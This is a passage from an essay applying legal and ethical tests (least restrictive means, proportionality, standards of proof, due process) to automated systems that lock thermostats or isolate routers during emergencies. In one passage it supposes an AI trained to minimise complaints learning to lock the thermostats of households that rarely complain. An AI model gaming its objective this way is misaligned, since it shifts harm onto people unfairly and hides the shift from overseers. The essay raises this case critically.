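Smith thinks this objection has some force, but that officials may sometimes use coercion even after neglecting a threat. A hospital that never improved its ventilation or screened its visitors may have to ban visits during an outbreak. If its past failures made a ban impermissible, patients would suffer for the hospital's mistakes. Even Schwartz would not blame the defender for shooting the attacker. The agency that has to act may also be different from the one that neglected the problem. Smith still holds officials accountable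 for both the neglect and the loss of liberty it caused.

A government could reply that each emergency is a new threat and that governments should be judged only on the tools they have at the time. Schwartz doubts that the passage of time alone turns one threat into another. That doubt seems right for heatwaves, which a utility can expect almost every summer.

Whether unbuilt capacity counts as an alternative depends on how long the coordinator has had to build it. A battery the utility never bought can't cool a baby's room tonight, just as Walsh couldn't send Lake to a home that did not exist. Emergency building may not help in time either. Savulescu notes that the UK's temporary Nightingale hospitals failed partly because they had too few staff.

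But this excuse should be temporary, because *Enhorn* requires authorities to keep considering alternatives for as long as they use their power. A utility that locks thermostats in July because it has no batteries could have some by the following July. If it has not worked out what they would cost, it has failed to consider alternatives, much as Sweden did in *Enhorn*.

The coordinator does not have to build everything that could conceivably help. The D.C. Circuit asked for an earnest effort to use the community's available resources, not for care that only the wealthy could afford. Suppose a utility expects to lock 1,000 thermostats on several evenings each summer, saving 1,000 kW each time. It could instead enrol another 1,270 homes, which would save about as much if 79% complied. At $50 per home, that would cost $63,500 a year, or about a dollar for each of the 62,500 homes it already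 calls on. The utility could hardly say that this alternative was unavailable. It would have a much better case if the only alternative were a new $500 million power station.

Legislators can also require authorities to build alternatives in advance. A part of England's 2025 Act, not yet in force in June 2026, would require the health bodies that pay for local services to try to meet the needs of people with autism or learning disabilities without detaining them. A similar duty could require utilities to develop voluntary programmes before they may lock anyone's thermostat. Smith adds that the people most opposed to coercion should support such preparation most strongly. A utility has few options if a customer objects both to lockouts and to paying a dollar to avoid them.

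### What a household loses

To find the mildest measure, a coordinator also needs a way to compare what people lose. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, distinguishes a quantitative approach from a qualitative one. The quantitative approach counts the options that a measure takes away, so barring an infected man from work and from visiting friends is more restrictive than barring him only from work.

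Byskov prefers to judge a measure qualitatively, by whether it takes away especially valuable freedoms. Being able to care for your children matters more than being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. Removing one important option can therefore be worse than removing many trivial ones. The same measure can also burden people differently. Isolation is harder on a disabled person who depends on relatives for care than on someone who can manage alone.

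A utility might be able to save the same amount of power by either limiting a home to 2 kW or locking its thermostat at 79°F. The limit seems to rule out more options, because it affects everything in the house that uses power. But a family with a baby might prefer it, since they could switch off everything else and run a small air conditioner in the bedroom. A household cooking dinner for eight might prefer the lockout. Neither measure is the least restrictive for everyone.

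Byskov's approach requires someone to decide which freedoms are valuable, and a coordinator could easily get this wrong. The coordinator can avoid some mistakes by letting each household choose among measures that work equally well. The D.C. Circuit suggested something similar when it asked the trial court to look for a treatment that Lake might be willing to accept.

### A different measure for each household

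The medical officer in Enhorn's case could give one patient written instructions and visit him at home. A coordinator may be able to set a different limit for each of 1,000 homes and revise them all every five minutes. The same rule therefore requires more of the coordinator, because it has more alternatives.

Suppose a utility needs to cut 1,000 kW of demand from 1,000 homes that have refused to cooperate, and 100 of them contain a baby or someone who is ill. Locking every thermostat would cut 1 kW per home. Exempting the 100 homes would raise the cut to about 1.11 kW for each of the other 900. The total reduction would be the same, and the people most likely to suffer would keep control of their cooling. A uniform lockout is therefore not the least restrictive means if the utility can identify those homes and the extra burden on the others is small.

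However, identifying them could also do harm. Allen and Selgelid's condition covers privacy and fairness as well as liberty, so a system that used motion sensors to look for babies in people's bedrooms might cause more infringement than it prevented. Letting households register for an exemption in spring would be less intrusive. Some people would probably register falsely, and if 300 homes claimed the exemption, the other 700 would have to save about 1.43 kW each. The utility would then have to decide whether checking the claims was worth the intrusion.

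Different treatment also needs a relevant reason. Savulescu argues that it wasn't unjust discrimination to quarantine travellers from high-risk areas, because they were more likely to carry the virus. Illness is similarly relevant to who should keep their air conditioning. A record of not complaining is irrelevant, but an AI trained to minimise complaints might learn to lock the thermostats of people who rarely call the help desk, even if other people would be harmed less by losing control of theirs.

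Some controls act too fast for anyone to look for milder options at the time. For example, a relay can disconnect a circuit within a second, which leaves no time to check who lives there. The people who choose the circuits months earlier do have time to check, so the duty to look for milder options falls on them.

### What the coordinator should record

After *Enhorn*, a coordinator would be unwise to rely on a general statement that it had tried persuasion. For each override, it should record the aim, the milder measures and combinations it considered, how much it expected each to achieve, and why it thought they would not be enough. The record should cover the individual holdout as well as the programme, since a measure that fails with most people may work with that person.

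The coordinator does not always have to try milder measures first. Childress and colleagues require a good-faith belief, backed by reasons, that coercion is necessary, but in many contexts they don't require proof that the alternatives have failed. Smith agrees that waiting for milder measures to fail could do serious harm in a crisis. Allen and Selgelid doubt that the burden of proof should always fall on those who propose the stricter measure, because delay can also lead to deaths. They suggest judging how well a measure meets each condition, not just whether it does, so that the judgment can take uncertainty into account.

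These are good reasons to be lenient with a health officer facing a new disease. A utility has less excuse for not knowing what works, because it can test bonuses and warnings on ordinary evenings, when a failed test does little damage.

Çetin and colleagues' finding that e-mail had no detectable effect would justify not sending the infected router's owner a fifth e-mail, but the provider should still consider a phone call, a warning page that the owner can click past, or blocking only the attack traffic. If the router is helping to keep a hospital offline and the provider can't isolate the attack traffic, the provider has a good reason not to wait for the owner to return a call.

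If enough other drivers already take a detour, as they can in Pigou's two-road example, the least restrictive way to treat a driver who refuses it is to leave that driver alone.

The coordinator also has to keep its record up to date during the override, because the justification for the override can lapse at any moment. Swedish courts reviewed Enhorn's isolation about every six months, but a utility that receives new measurements every few minutes can review a lockout every few minutes. The Southwest Power Pool's top-level alert in July 2026 lasted a couple of hours, so a thermostat locked for a fixed four hours would have stayed locked after the emergency eased. If a utility has locked 1,000 homes that save 1 kW each and its shortfall drops to 400 kW, it should unlock 600 of them, starting with the households that are suffering most.

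## Proportionality

A lockout can be the mildest measure that works and still do more harm than it prevents. If locking a thousand thermostats is the only way to spare one street a ten-minute power cut, it is the least restrictive means, but few people would think the lockout worthwhile. Courts apply a proportionality test to such cases, which requires that a constraint serve a legitimate aim, help achieve it, be necessary, and do no more harm than good.

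### The four steps

The best-known version of the proportionality test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Under Canadian law at the time, anyone caught with illegal drugs had to prove that they did not intend to sell them. The court had to decide whether this was a reasonable limit on the right to be presumed innocent. Chief Justice Brian Dickson set out four steps and required the government to show that its law passed them all.

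The aim must first be "pressing and substantial". Preventing a blackout clearly qualifies, but the court has not traditionally accepted cost or administrative convenience alone, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law. A utility that locked thermostats just because evening power was expensive would fail at this step.

The measure must also be suitable, meaning rationally connected to the aim. The law in *Oakes* failed this test. The court accepted that fighting drug trafficking was important, but thought it irrational to infer from a small amount of drugs that the owner meant to sell them. A coordinator would make a similar mistake if it presumed that every household with an offline thermostat was using too much power.

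The third step, necessity, requires the least restrictive means. Dickson wrote that a law should impair a right "as little as possible", but Bredt and Pessione (2013) point out in *The Death of Oakes* that within months he softened this to "as little as is reasonably possible". The last step weighs the harm a measure does against the good it achieves, so a more severe harm requires a more important aim.

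The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which interpret the main international treaty on civil and political rights, set a similar test. A limit on a right must respond to a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim, be proportionate to that aim, and be no more restrictive than the aim requires. The state must justify the limit. The principles define public safety narrowly, as protection against danger to people's lives or physical integrity, or serious damage to their property. Under this definition, a coordinator could invoke public safety to prevent a blackout but not to shorten commutes.

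The principles are stricter when an emergency is so grave that a state suspends rights altogether. Each measure must then respond to an actual or imminent danger. Officials may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger", so a forecast that next week will be hot would not be enough.

Canadian courts rarely decide a case at the last step of the proportionality test, where they weigh a law's benefits against its harms. Bredt and Pessione cite the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg's observation that nearly all cases are decided on necessity, and the Department of Justice Canada lists only one, from 2016, in which a law passed the first three steps and failed the last. Judges who find a law too harsh can usually point to a milder one, so they don't have to decide whether the aim justified the harm. A coordinator may not be able to avoid that decision. If its software has compared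 thousands of combinations of measures and found nothing milder that works, the coordinator still has to decide whether the benefits of the best one justify its harms.

### Two vaccination cases

In 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in the past five years. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. He argued that enforcing the law against someone who objected was an assault on his person.

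In *Jacobson v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination by seven votes to two. It held that judges may strike down a health law only if the law has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invades constitutional rights. This test covers a law's aim and, loosely, its suitability. The court declined to examine necessity because it thought legislatures should choose between methods of fighting the disease. It left some room for balancing in extreme cases, such as that of an adult whose health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman in the last degree".

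More than a century later, *Vavřička v. Czech Republic* (2021) had a similar result after a much fuller examination. Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička refused some of the vaccinations and had to pay a fine and costs of about €110, while nursery schools turned away other families' unvaccinated children. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to private life, by sixteen votes to one (*Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination*, 2021).

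The families' supporters pointed out that many European countries only recommend vaccination. The judges replied that they had to decide only whether the Czech Republic had stayed within its "margin of appreciation", the discretion the court leaves to states, and not whether it could have chosen a less prescriptive policy. They thought this margin should be wide, partly because European states disagree about the best way to achieve high vaccination rates.

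The same court had required detention to be a last resort in *Enhorn*. The two cases differ most obviously in how much each person lost. Enhorn spent about a year and a half in confinement, while Vavřička paid a modest fine that the authorities could impose only once. Toebes adds in *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)* that the *Vavřička* judgment relies on the best interests of children, so it does not apply directly to other groups.

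Neither law allowed anyone to vaccinate a person by force, although the Massachusetts court did order Jacobson's detention until he paid his fine. The two cases therefore support making people pay if they refuse, or excluding them from a service for a time, much more than they support a thermostat that a household cannot turn down. The judges also deferred to elected legislatures, so a utility that designs its own lockout can't claim the same deference unless a legislature has approved the lockout.

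### Testing whether compulsion works

Courts are often lenient about suitability. In Canada, the government may need to show only that it is reasonable to suppose a measure could help. Psychiatry provides a good reason to demand more when a measure can be tested.

Community treatment orders let psychiatrists in England and Wales set conditions for patients who leave hospital, such as taking medication, and recall them if necessary. The orders are supposed to prevent relapses. *Community treatment orders* (Burns and Molodynski, 2014) describes OCTET, a trial that tested this on 333 patients with psychosis. Patients were randomly assigned to an order or to a short period of leave from hospital before voluntary care. The two groups saw their clinical teams equally often.

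| Result | Treatment order | Short leave |
|---|---|---|
| Median time under initial compulsion | 183 days | 8 days |
| Readmitted within a year | 36% | 36% |
| Time in hospital | 41.5 days | 48 days |

The difference in hospital time was small enough to be due to chance. Burns and Molodynski concluded that the orders greatly restricted patients' liberty without any obvious benefit, and called for a halt to new orders outside research.

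The trial had weaknesses. More than a fifth of the patients did not get their assigned treatment. *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders* (Curtis, 2014) argues that the trial studied the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists probably didn't use the orders assertively. But *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016) found that 40% of 198 patients were recalled to hospital during a three-year follow-up, so doctors did make considerable use of their powers.

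Later research mostly agrees with OCTET. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* cites a 2018 review of 41 studies that found no consistent evidence that the orders reduced readmissions or shortened hospital stays. In 2026, *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders* compared 5,506 patients on orders in New South Wales, Australia, with 9,761 similar patients. The orders made no significant difference to readmissions overall, and patients on them spent more days in hospital. But among patients with non-affective psychosis, a group that includes schizophrenia, the odds of readmission were about a third lower for those on an order.

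OCTET could have missed an effect of that size. Reducing the odds by a third would lower a readmission rate of 36% to about 27%, a drop of about nine percentage points. OCTET had about 166 patients in each group, so its margin of error was roughly ten points. But doctors in New South Wales chose who received an order, so the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure. The orders may help some patients, but there is no good evidence that they help most.

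Some psychiatrists stopped entering patients into the OCTET trial because they had seen "with their own eyes" that community treatment orders work. Burns and Molodynski reply that nobody can see this, since a doctor who watches one patient stay well can't tell what would have happened without the order. Grid operators could easily make the same mistake. The Southwest Power Pool got through its emergency of July 2026 without cutting off anyone's power. If its utilities had locked thermostats that evening, the operators would probably have credited the lockout.

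A utility can measure how much power a lockout saves by testing it on randomly chosen volunteers before relying on it. If locked homes use 1 kW less than unlocked homes that received the same request, the lockout saves 1 kW per home. If occupants of the locked homes plug in portable air conditioners, it may save almost nothing.

### Small gains to many, a large loss to one

Even when a measure works and nothing milder would, someone has to weigh its benefits to some people against its harms to others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Waiting an hour until the match ends wouldn't make his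 injury worse, but he would be in agony the whole time. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

The same conflict can arise on a road. Suppose a traffic system can save a million drivers one minute each by closing a junction to through traffic. A minibus driver refuses the detour because it would make a passenger with kidney failure miss a dialysis session. The system could lower a barrier and make the minibus turn round.

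*Full aggregation* adds up everyone's gains and losses and chooses the option with the best total. One minute for each of a million drivers adds up to about 1.9 years. If missing the session carries a 1% chance of death, and death would shorten the passenger's life by five years, the average loss is 0.05 years, or about 18 days. This strongly favors the barrier, and would still favor it with only 27,000 drivers. The main objection is that nobody suffers the combined loss of 1.9 years, and no single driver could reasonably ask the passenger to take that risk for the sake of one minute.

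*Rejecting aggregation* means comparing people one at a time and helping whoever has the most to lose. On this view, the minibus gets through and the station rescues Jones. But it would also be right to save one person from death rather than a million from losing both legs, which is very hard to accept. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between people with equally strong claims, but that doesn't help when the losses are slightly unequal.

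*Limited aggregation* is meant to avoid both problems. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that we should add up only those claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On his view, a claim is strong enough if the person who has it may put their own smaller loss ahead of a stranger's larger one. You may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, for example, so many people's legs can together outweigh one life. But you may not let a stranger miss dialysis to save yourself a minute, so the drivers' minutes don't count against the missed session, even if there are a hundred million drivers.

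The main objection to limited aggregation is that its judgments can go round in a circle. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest competing claim, and a coordinator can protect one of three groups:

- Ana, who would lose 100 units of wellbeing
- ten people who would each lose 15
- a hundred people who would each lose 2

Suppose Ana would lose 100, ten people would lose 15 each, and a hundred people would lose 2 each. Smaller losses count against a larger one only if each is more than a tenth of it. The ten people's losses outweigh Ana's, because 15 is more than a tenth of 100 and their losses total 150. The hundred people's losses outweigh those of the ten, because 2 is more than a tenth of 15 and their losses total 200. But Ana's loss outweighs those of the hundred, because 2 is less than a tenth of 100, so their losses don't count against hers.

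If the coordinator can protect Ana, the ten or the hundred, it can ignore the hundred and protect the ten. If it can no longer protect Ana, it should protect the hundred. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Critics find this irrational, since losing the chance to help Ana seems to be no reason to abandon the ten.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross raises a different objection. A lower speed limit would save lives and add only a few minutes to each driver's trip, yet most people don't think we are obliged to keep lowering it. Defenders can reply that each driver shares both the risk and the convenience of a faster road. That reply doesn't apply to the dialysis passenger, who would bear all of the risk so that other people could save a minute.

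The example also assumes that each driver loses nothing more than a minute. If one of the million drivers is taking a child with a severe allergic reaction to hospital, the delay could kill the child. The child's claim is then as serious as the passenger's, and a coordinator should consider it separately instead of counting it as one more minute.

### When lives are at stake on both sides

Preventing a blackout is different from shortening commutes because a blackout can kill people. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of homes lost power. The count includes 161 deaths from hypothermia and 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning, but also some from crashes on icy roads, so the loss of power did not cause every death. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New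 York City.

Under all three views, a coordinator may take such deaths seriously, but it still has to consider how much each additional lockout helps. The utility in the earlier example expects a 5% chance of an outage with voluntary measures, 2% if it locks 1,000 thermostats and 1% if it locks 10,000. Suppose each lockout has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death from heat. The table compares a local outage that would kill two people with a regional blackout that would kill 90.

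| Lockouts | Average deaths prevented, local outage | Average deaths prevented, regional blackout | Average deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| Next 9,000 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The first 1,000 lockouts prevent more deaths than they cause, whether the danger is local or a regional blackout. The next 9,000 do so only if they help prevent a regional blackout. If the danger is local, all 10,000 together prevent 0.08 deaths and cause 0.10, so a utility that looked only at the average effect would miss that a smaller programme would save lives.

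Preventing slightly more deaths than a measure causes may not be enough to justify it. If the people who refuse to cooperate are bystanders rather than threats, the good must greatly outweigh the harm. If someone dies because of a lockout, the AI has caused that death. A measure that prevents six deaths for each one it causes is much easier to justify than one that prevents two.

The Czech vaccination programme also puts some people at risk to protect others. According to the Czech government, five or six of about 100,000 children vaccinated each year suffer serious and possibly lifelong harm. The court in *Vavřička* still thought the state could ask people to accept vaccination in the name of "social solidarity" when the risk to them was remote, to protect those who cannot have the vaccine. A utility could similarly ask healthy households to spend an evening at 79°F to protect a neighbour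 on a ventilator, as long as the risk to those households is also remote.

### Exemptions for people who need power to stay well

Some people are at much greater risk than others. Suppose 1% of the next 9,000 homes account for 90% of the deaths the lockouts would cause. If the utility exempts those 90 homes, the average number of deaths caused falls from 0.09 to 0.009, while the number prevented in the local outage falls only from 0.02 to 0.0198. The lockouts would then prevent about twice as many deaths as they cause. An exemption can turn a disproportionate programme into one that at least saves lives overall.

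Both vaccination cases involved medical exemptions. The Czech duty does not apply to children who have a permanent medical reason not to have a vaccine. The Massachusetts statute mentioned an exemption only for children unfit for vaccination, but the US Supreme Court said that it would presume an exception for adults if vaccination would seriously damage their health. This exception did not help Jacobson, because he offered to prove that a vaccination had made him very ill as a child, not that he was unfit for one in 1902.

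The exemption has to fit the constraint. A 2 kW limit could turn off a ventilator or an oxygen concentrator if the household goes over it and the supply cuts out, but a locked thermostat wouldn't. Someone whose medicine makes it harder to cope with heat may own no medical equipment, yet need an exemption from a thermostat lockout more than a ventilator user with a separate cooling system. A coordinator that exempted only people with registered medical equipment would miss such patients.

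Exempting people from an override doesn't protect them from a blackout. California's Medical Baseline programme gives people who rely on powered medical equipment extra electricity at the lowest rate. They also get extra warnings before utilities shut off lines to prevent wildfires, but the programme doesn't guarantee their power will stay on. A relay that disconnects a whole circuit can't spare one home on it. People who need a ventilator therefore have more reason than most to want the coordinator to prevent a blackout, and a battery at home may protect them better than an exemption.

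### Putting a limit into an objective function

Software that allocates roads or power usually works by maximising an objective function, a formula that gives each possible allocation a single score. A simple one for the traffic system would be

score = minutes saved − *W* × missed dialysis sessions.

If *W* is 500,000, the system will lower the barrier for a million drivers. If an engineer raises *W* to a million, the system will let the minibus through when a million drivers are waiting, but not when there is one more. For any finite value of *W*, enough people waiting will outweigh the passenger. An infinite value always protects the passenger, but then even a one-in-a-billion chance of a missed session outweighs any amount of time, and the system can hardly ever close a road.

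Engineers often add constraints to the goal a system pursues. Software that plans the output of power stations, for example, minimises cost while keeping the load on every line below a safe limit. A traffic system could likewise maximise the time it saves while never exposing any individual to more than a fixed risk of serious harm. It could then not exceed that limit for one passenger in order to save time for a million drivers. But when every option would break the limit, as may happen in a grid emergency, the system needs a second rule, such as choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths.

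Limited aggregation is harder to build in. A score that reproduced its judgments about Ana and the other two groups would have to satisfy

score(ten) > score(Ana), score(hundred) > score(ten), score(Ana) > score(hundred).

No fixed objective function that scores each outcome on its own can follow the limited view in every case. A program can follow it by first looking at all the options, then finding the strongest claim, discarding claims that are too weak to count against it, and adding up the rest. But its ranking of two options may then change when an engineer adds a third, which makes the program harder to test and its decisions harder to explain to the people they affect.

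## Evidence about the individual and the right to be heard

Even a proportionate measure wrongs someone if the coordinator has its facts wrong. An internet provider may isolate a router that is not infected, and a household that seems to be ignoring an emergency may be away from home and have a faulty thermostat. Courts that deal with detention therefore ask for proof about the particular person and a chance for that person to dispute it.

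### Proof about one person

In May 1968 Frits Winterwerp, a Dutchman who had apparently suffered severe brain damage in an accident, stole documents from a registry office. Police later found him naked on a bed in his cell, and the mayor of Amersfoort sent him to a psychiatric hospital under an emergency procedure. Six weeks later his wife obtained a court order to keep him there, and judges renewed it year after year on reports from the doctor treating him. Nobody told him about these proceedings or let him speak at them.

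In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for detaining someone because of mental illness:

- Except in an emergency, objective medical evidence must reliably show that the person has a true mental disorder.
- The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants confinement.
- Confinement may continue only as long as the disorder does.

The judges found the medical evidence sound, so the detention was lawful. Winterwerp still won, because the courts that made the orders had never heard him. A court did hear his first request for release, but a prosecutor rejected three later ones as hopeless without passing them on. The Dutch government argued that he could have hired a lawyer if he had well-founded grounds. The judges replied that he did not have to show good grounds to get into court, because it was the court's job to decide whether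 his grounds were good. A utility would make the same mistake if it refused to hear appeals from every household whose meter readings looked bad.

Isolating a router is far less serious than confining a person, so *Winterwerp* does not bind an internet provider, but its conditions are easy to apply to one. The provider should show that this router is infected and that the infection does enough harm to justify isolation, and it should reconnect the owner once the router is clean. The last condition requires recent evidence. Most infected customers in Çetin and colleagues' experiment were clean within two weeks even without a notice, so a two-week-old detection is weak evidence that a router is still infected.

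Strong evidence about a group does not meet these conditions. In Wilkinson's example, 99 of the 100 people in a crowd took part in a killing, yet a 99% probability of guilt isn't enough to convict any one of the 100. The philosopher David Enoch and colleagues have developed one answer, which is that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If an infected router had been clean, a test of it would probably have come out differently, but the infection rate on the street would have been almost the same. Individual evidence also gives the owner something to dispute. The owner can show that the router was unplugged that night, but has no way to answer evidence about the neighbours' routers.

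Evidence about what someone will do is harder to get than evidence about an infection. A psychiatrist in *Enhorn* thought anyone could only guess at the risk that Enhorn would infect others, and that his behaviour while at large was the best indication. A utility predicting whether a household will ignore tonight's request should likewise give more weight to the household's own record than to its postcode.

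### How certain the coordinator must be

In December 1975, police arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother, who then asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He had already been in Texas mental hospitals many times. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. Addington wanted the state to have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but the Texas Supreme Court thought proof on the balance of probabilities was enough, as in a dispute about money.

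In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court chose "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had dissented in Catherine Lake's case, wrote the opinion. On the balance of probabilities, the individual and the state share the risk of error about equally. Burger thought this unfair when a mistake would hurt the individual much more than the state. He also feared that a jury might commit someone for behaving oddly a few times, as everybody does at some point.

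Burger gave two main reasons for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. Psychiatrists might never be able to prove future danger to that standard, and doctors and relatives would have continuous opportunities to correct a wrongful commitment. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the court should have required the criminal standard, because the lower one violates patients' liberty and serves neither their health nor public safety. Burger's point about later correction is weak for a thermostat lockout, which may end before anyone notices the mistake.

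A simple calculation shows why the standard should depend on what is at stake. Let *C* be the harm of constraining someone who is no threat, and *B* the harm of leaving a real threat alone. Constraining the person does less harm on average if the probability that they are a threat is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If wrongly constraining someone and wrongly leaving them unconstrained are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If wrongly constraining them is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Courts do not put numbers on their standards, but a coordinator's software needs a numerical threshold, and somebody should choose it deliberately.

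The threshold is much lower for mild measures. If failing to warn the owner of an infected router is 20 times as bad as sending a needless warning, the provider should send the warning whenever the chance of infection is above about 5%. The same evidence can therefore justify a text message but be far too weak to justify disconnection.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 router in 1,000 is infected. A detector catches 99% of infected routers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A provider with a million customers would get these results:

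| | Infected | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged routers are infected, or about 9%. The detector is right about 99% of routers, but there are so many clean ones that 1% of them far outnumber the infected. In general, if a share *p* of routers is infected, the detector catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged router is infected is

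*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This justifies warning the owner but not cutting the connection. To reach 75% with one test, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 3,000 clean routers.

If a second test with the same accuracy also flags the router, the probability that it is infected rises from 9% to about 91%, as long as the two tests' errors are independent. Running the same detector again may not help, because if it mistakes a games console's traffic for an attack on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday. The provider could also test only routers that are sending unusual traffic to a hospital under attack. If 1 in 10 of those is infected, a router flagged once has about a 92% chance of being infected.

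A single percentage for the whole detector can hide all this from its operator. Niazi, Hassani and Lee warn in *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026) that when a system acts automatically once a score crosses a threshold, it can end up scoring people by category instead of assessing them individually. The only reason anyone can then give for the decision is a score and a trigger rule, which leaves the affected person little to argue with.

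### How much process is due

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency decided that he was no longer disabled. The agency had sent him a questionnaire, told him what it proposed to do and let him reply in writing. He argued that officials also had to hold a hearing before they stopped the payments. The US Supreme Court's answer, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), depends on three factors:

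- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

The court decided that the hearing could wait until after the payments stopped, because the burden of holding it earlier would outweigh the benefit. It still required a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner".

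In the flagged-router example, suppose a wrongful disconnection costs a customer $50. A second, independent test would clear about 9,890 of the 9,990 clean routers, preventing almost $500,000 of harm, but would miss about 10 infected ones. That is roughly $45 of harm prevented per flagged router, and an automated test should cost much less. About 1,080 routers would remain flagged, of which 100 are clean. Calling all 1,080 owners could prevent at most another $5,000 of harm, or less than $5 per call. By this calculation, the provider should always run the second test, but might call customers before disconnecting them only if they would lose much more than $50, such as someone whose medical alarm uses the connection.

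The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, but many coordinators are private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the guarantee did not apply when a privately owned, heavily regulated utility cut off a customer. Four years later, in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft*, the Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill, and let them speak to an employee who could correct it, before cutting them off. Customers of a private utility may therefore lack protection that customers of a city-owned one have, unless state law or a regulator provides it.

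### Acting first and hearing afterwards

In October 1906 health inspectors in Chicago demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company, claiming the meat had gone bad. When the company refused, the inspectors stopped its entire business. The company argued that the city had to hold a hearing before destroying the poultry, and that there was no emergency because the meat would keep for three months.

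The US Supreme Court sided with the city in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). Officials could destroy the poultry before a hearing because the owner could sue them afterwards, and they would then have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat, whatever they themselves had found. The court left it largely to legislatures to decide when a hearing could wait, and pointed out that someone would have to guard the poultry until the hearing. But it said that stopping the company's other business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". By the same reasoning, an emergency that justifies isolating an infected router would not justify suspending the customer's telephone line to make them cooperate.

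The company's lawyer had reasonably objected that destroying the meat also destroyed the owner's evidence. Making the officials prove their case partly answers this objection. A coordinator can do better by keeping the sensor readings, the forecast and the version of the software that made the decision, and it should lose the case if it no longer has them.

The court also cited a Massachusetts decision about health officers who had killed a horse because they thought it had glanders, a contagious disease. The state could let the officers kill the horse without a hearing, but it could not make the owner bear the loss without one. A utility that locks the wrong thermostat should likewise pay for its mistake. Compensation makes up for lost property better than for injury, however, so the case for acting before a hearing is weaker when a mistake could injure someone.

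### When a grid has only seconds

An emergency should excuse the lack of a hearing only until there is time to hold one. A relay acts too fast to allow a hearing, but there is usually time for one before a thermostat lockout, because utilities usually see a heatwave coming days ahead and a shortage hours ahead. The judges in *Winterwerp* accepted the mayor's emergency order but had some hesitation about its lasting six weeks.

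Even when software has to act at once, people can be heard beforehand about the rules it will apply. In spring, for example, a utility can publish the reserve level at which it would lock thermostats, the highest temperature it would impose, the longest a lockout could last and who would be exempt. Households, doctors and consumer groups could then object before any lockout. If an AI instead sets its own thresholds during the emergency, no one can object to them or approve them in advance.

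The thermostat can notify people when the lockout begins. Its screen could show the reason, when the lockout will end and a number to call. An e-mail would be a poor substitute because people could easily miss it.

The phone number should reach a person who can unlock the thermostat. Suppose a utility locks the thermostats in 1,000 homes and 50 of them call in the first half hour. If each call takes six minutes, ten people can answer all of them in that time. If the utility has only five, it can unlock the waiting callers' thermostats first and check their reasons later, and it would lose at most 50 of the 1,000 kW it is saving. With 400 callers it would lose 400 kW, so it might then have to charge people who it later finds had lied.

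Human review doesn't protect anyone if the reviewer accepts whatever the software recommends. Niazi and colleagues point to research showing that people check automated output less carefully under time pressure, and that operators can have formal responsibility but little real control. Tracking how often reviewers reverse decisions is one useful check. If a provider disconnected every router in the earlier example after a single flag, a reviewer who upheld every disconnection would be wrong about 91% of the time.

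Each lockout should also expire unless the utility renews it, for example every 15 minutes, so that a household does not stay locked because somebody forgot about it. The timer should run inside the thermostat, so that the lockout ends even if the utility's servers or the home's internet connection fails.

Afterwards, someone outside the control room should review a random sample of all lockouts as well as the complaints, because people who are ill, away or unaware of a mistake often don't complain. The review also has to continue after the system has proved accurate once. Niazi and colleagues note that machine-learning models get worse as conditions move away from the data they learned from, and a record heatwave is such a change.

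### Cleaning private devices under a warrant

Governments already alter people's devices without asking them. On 12 November 2026, the US Justice Department announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that it had obtained a court's permission and removed malicious software from more than 100 servers. The Gootloader malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and criminals had used it in ransomware attacks that cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

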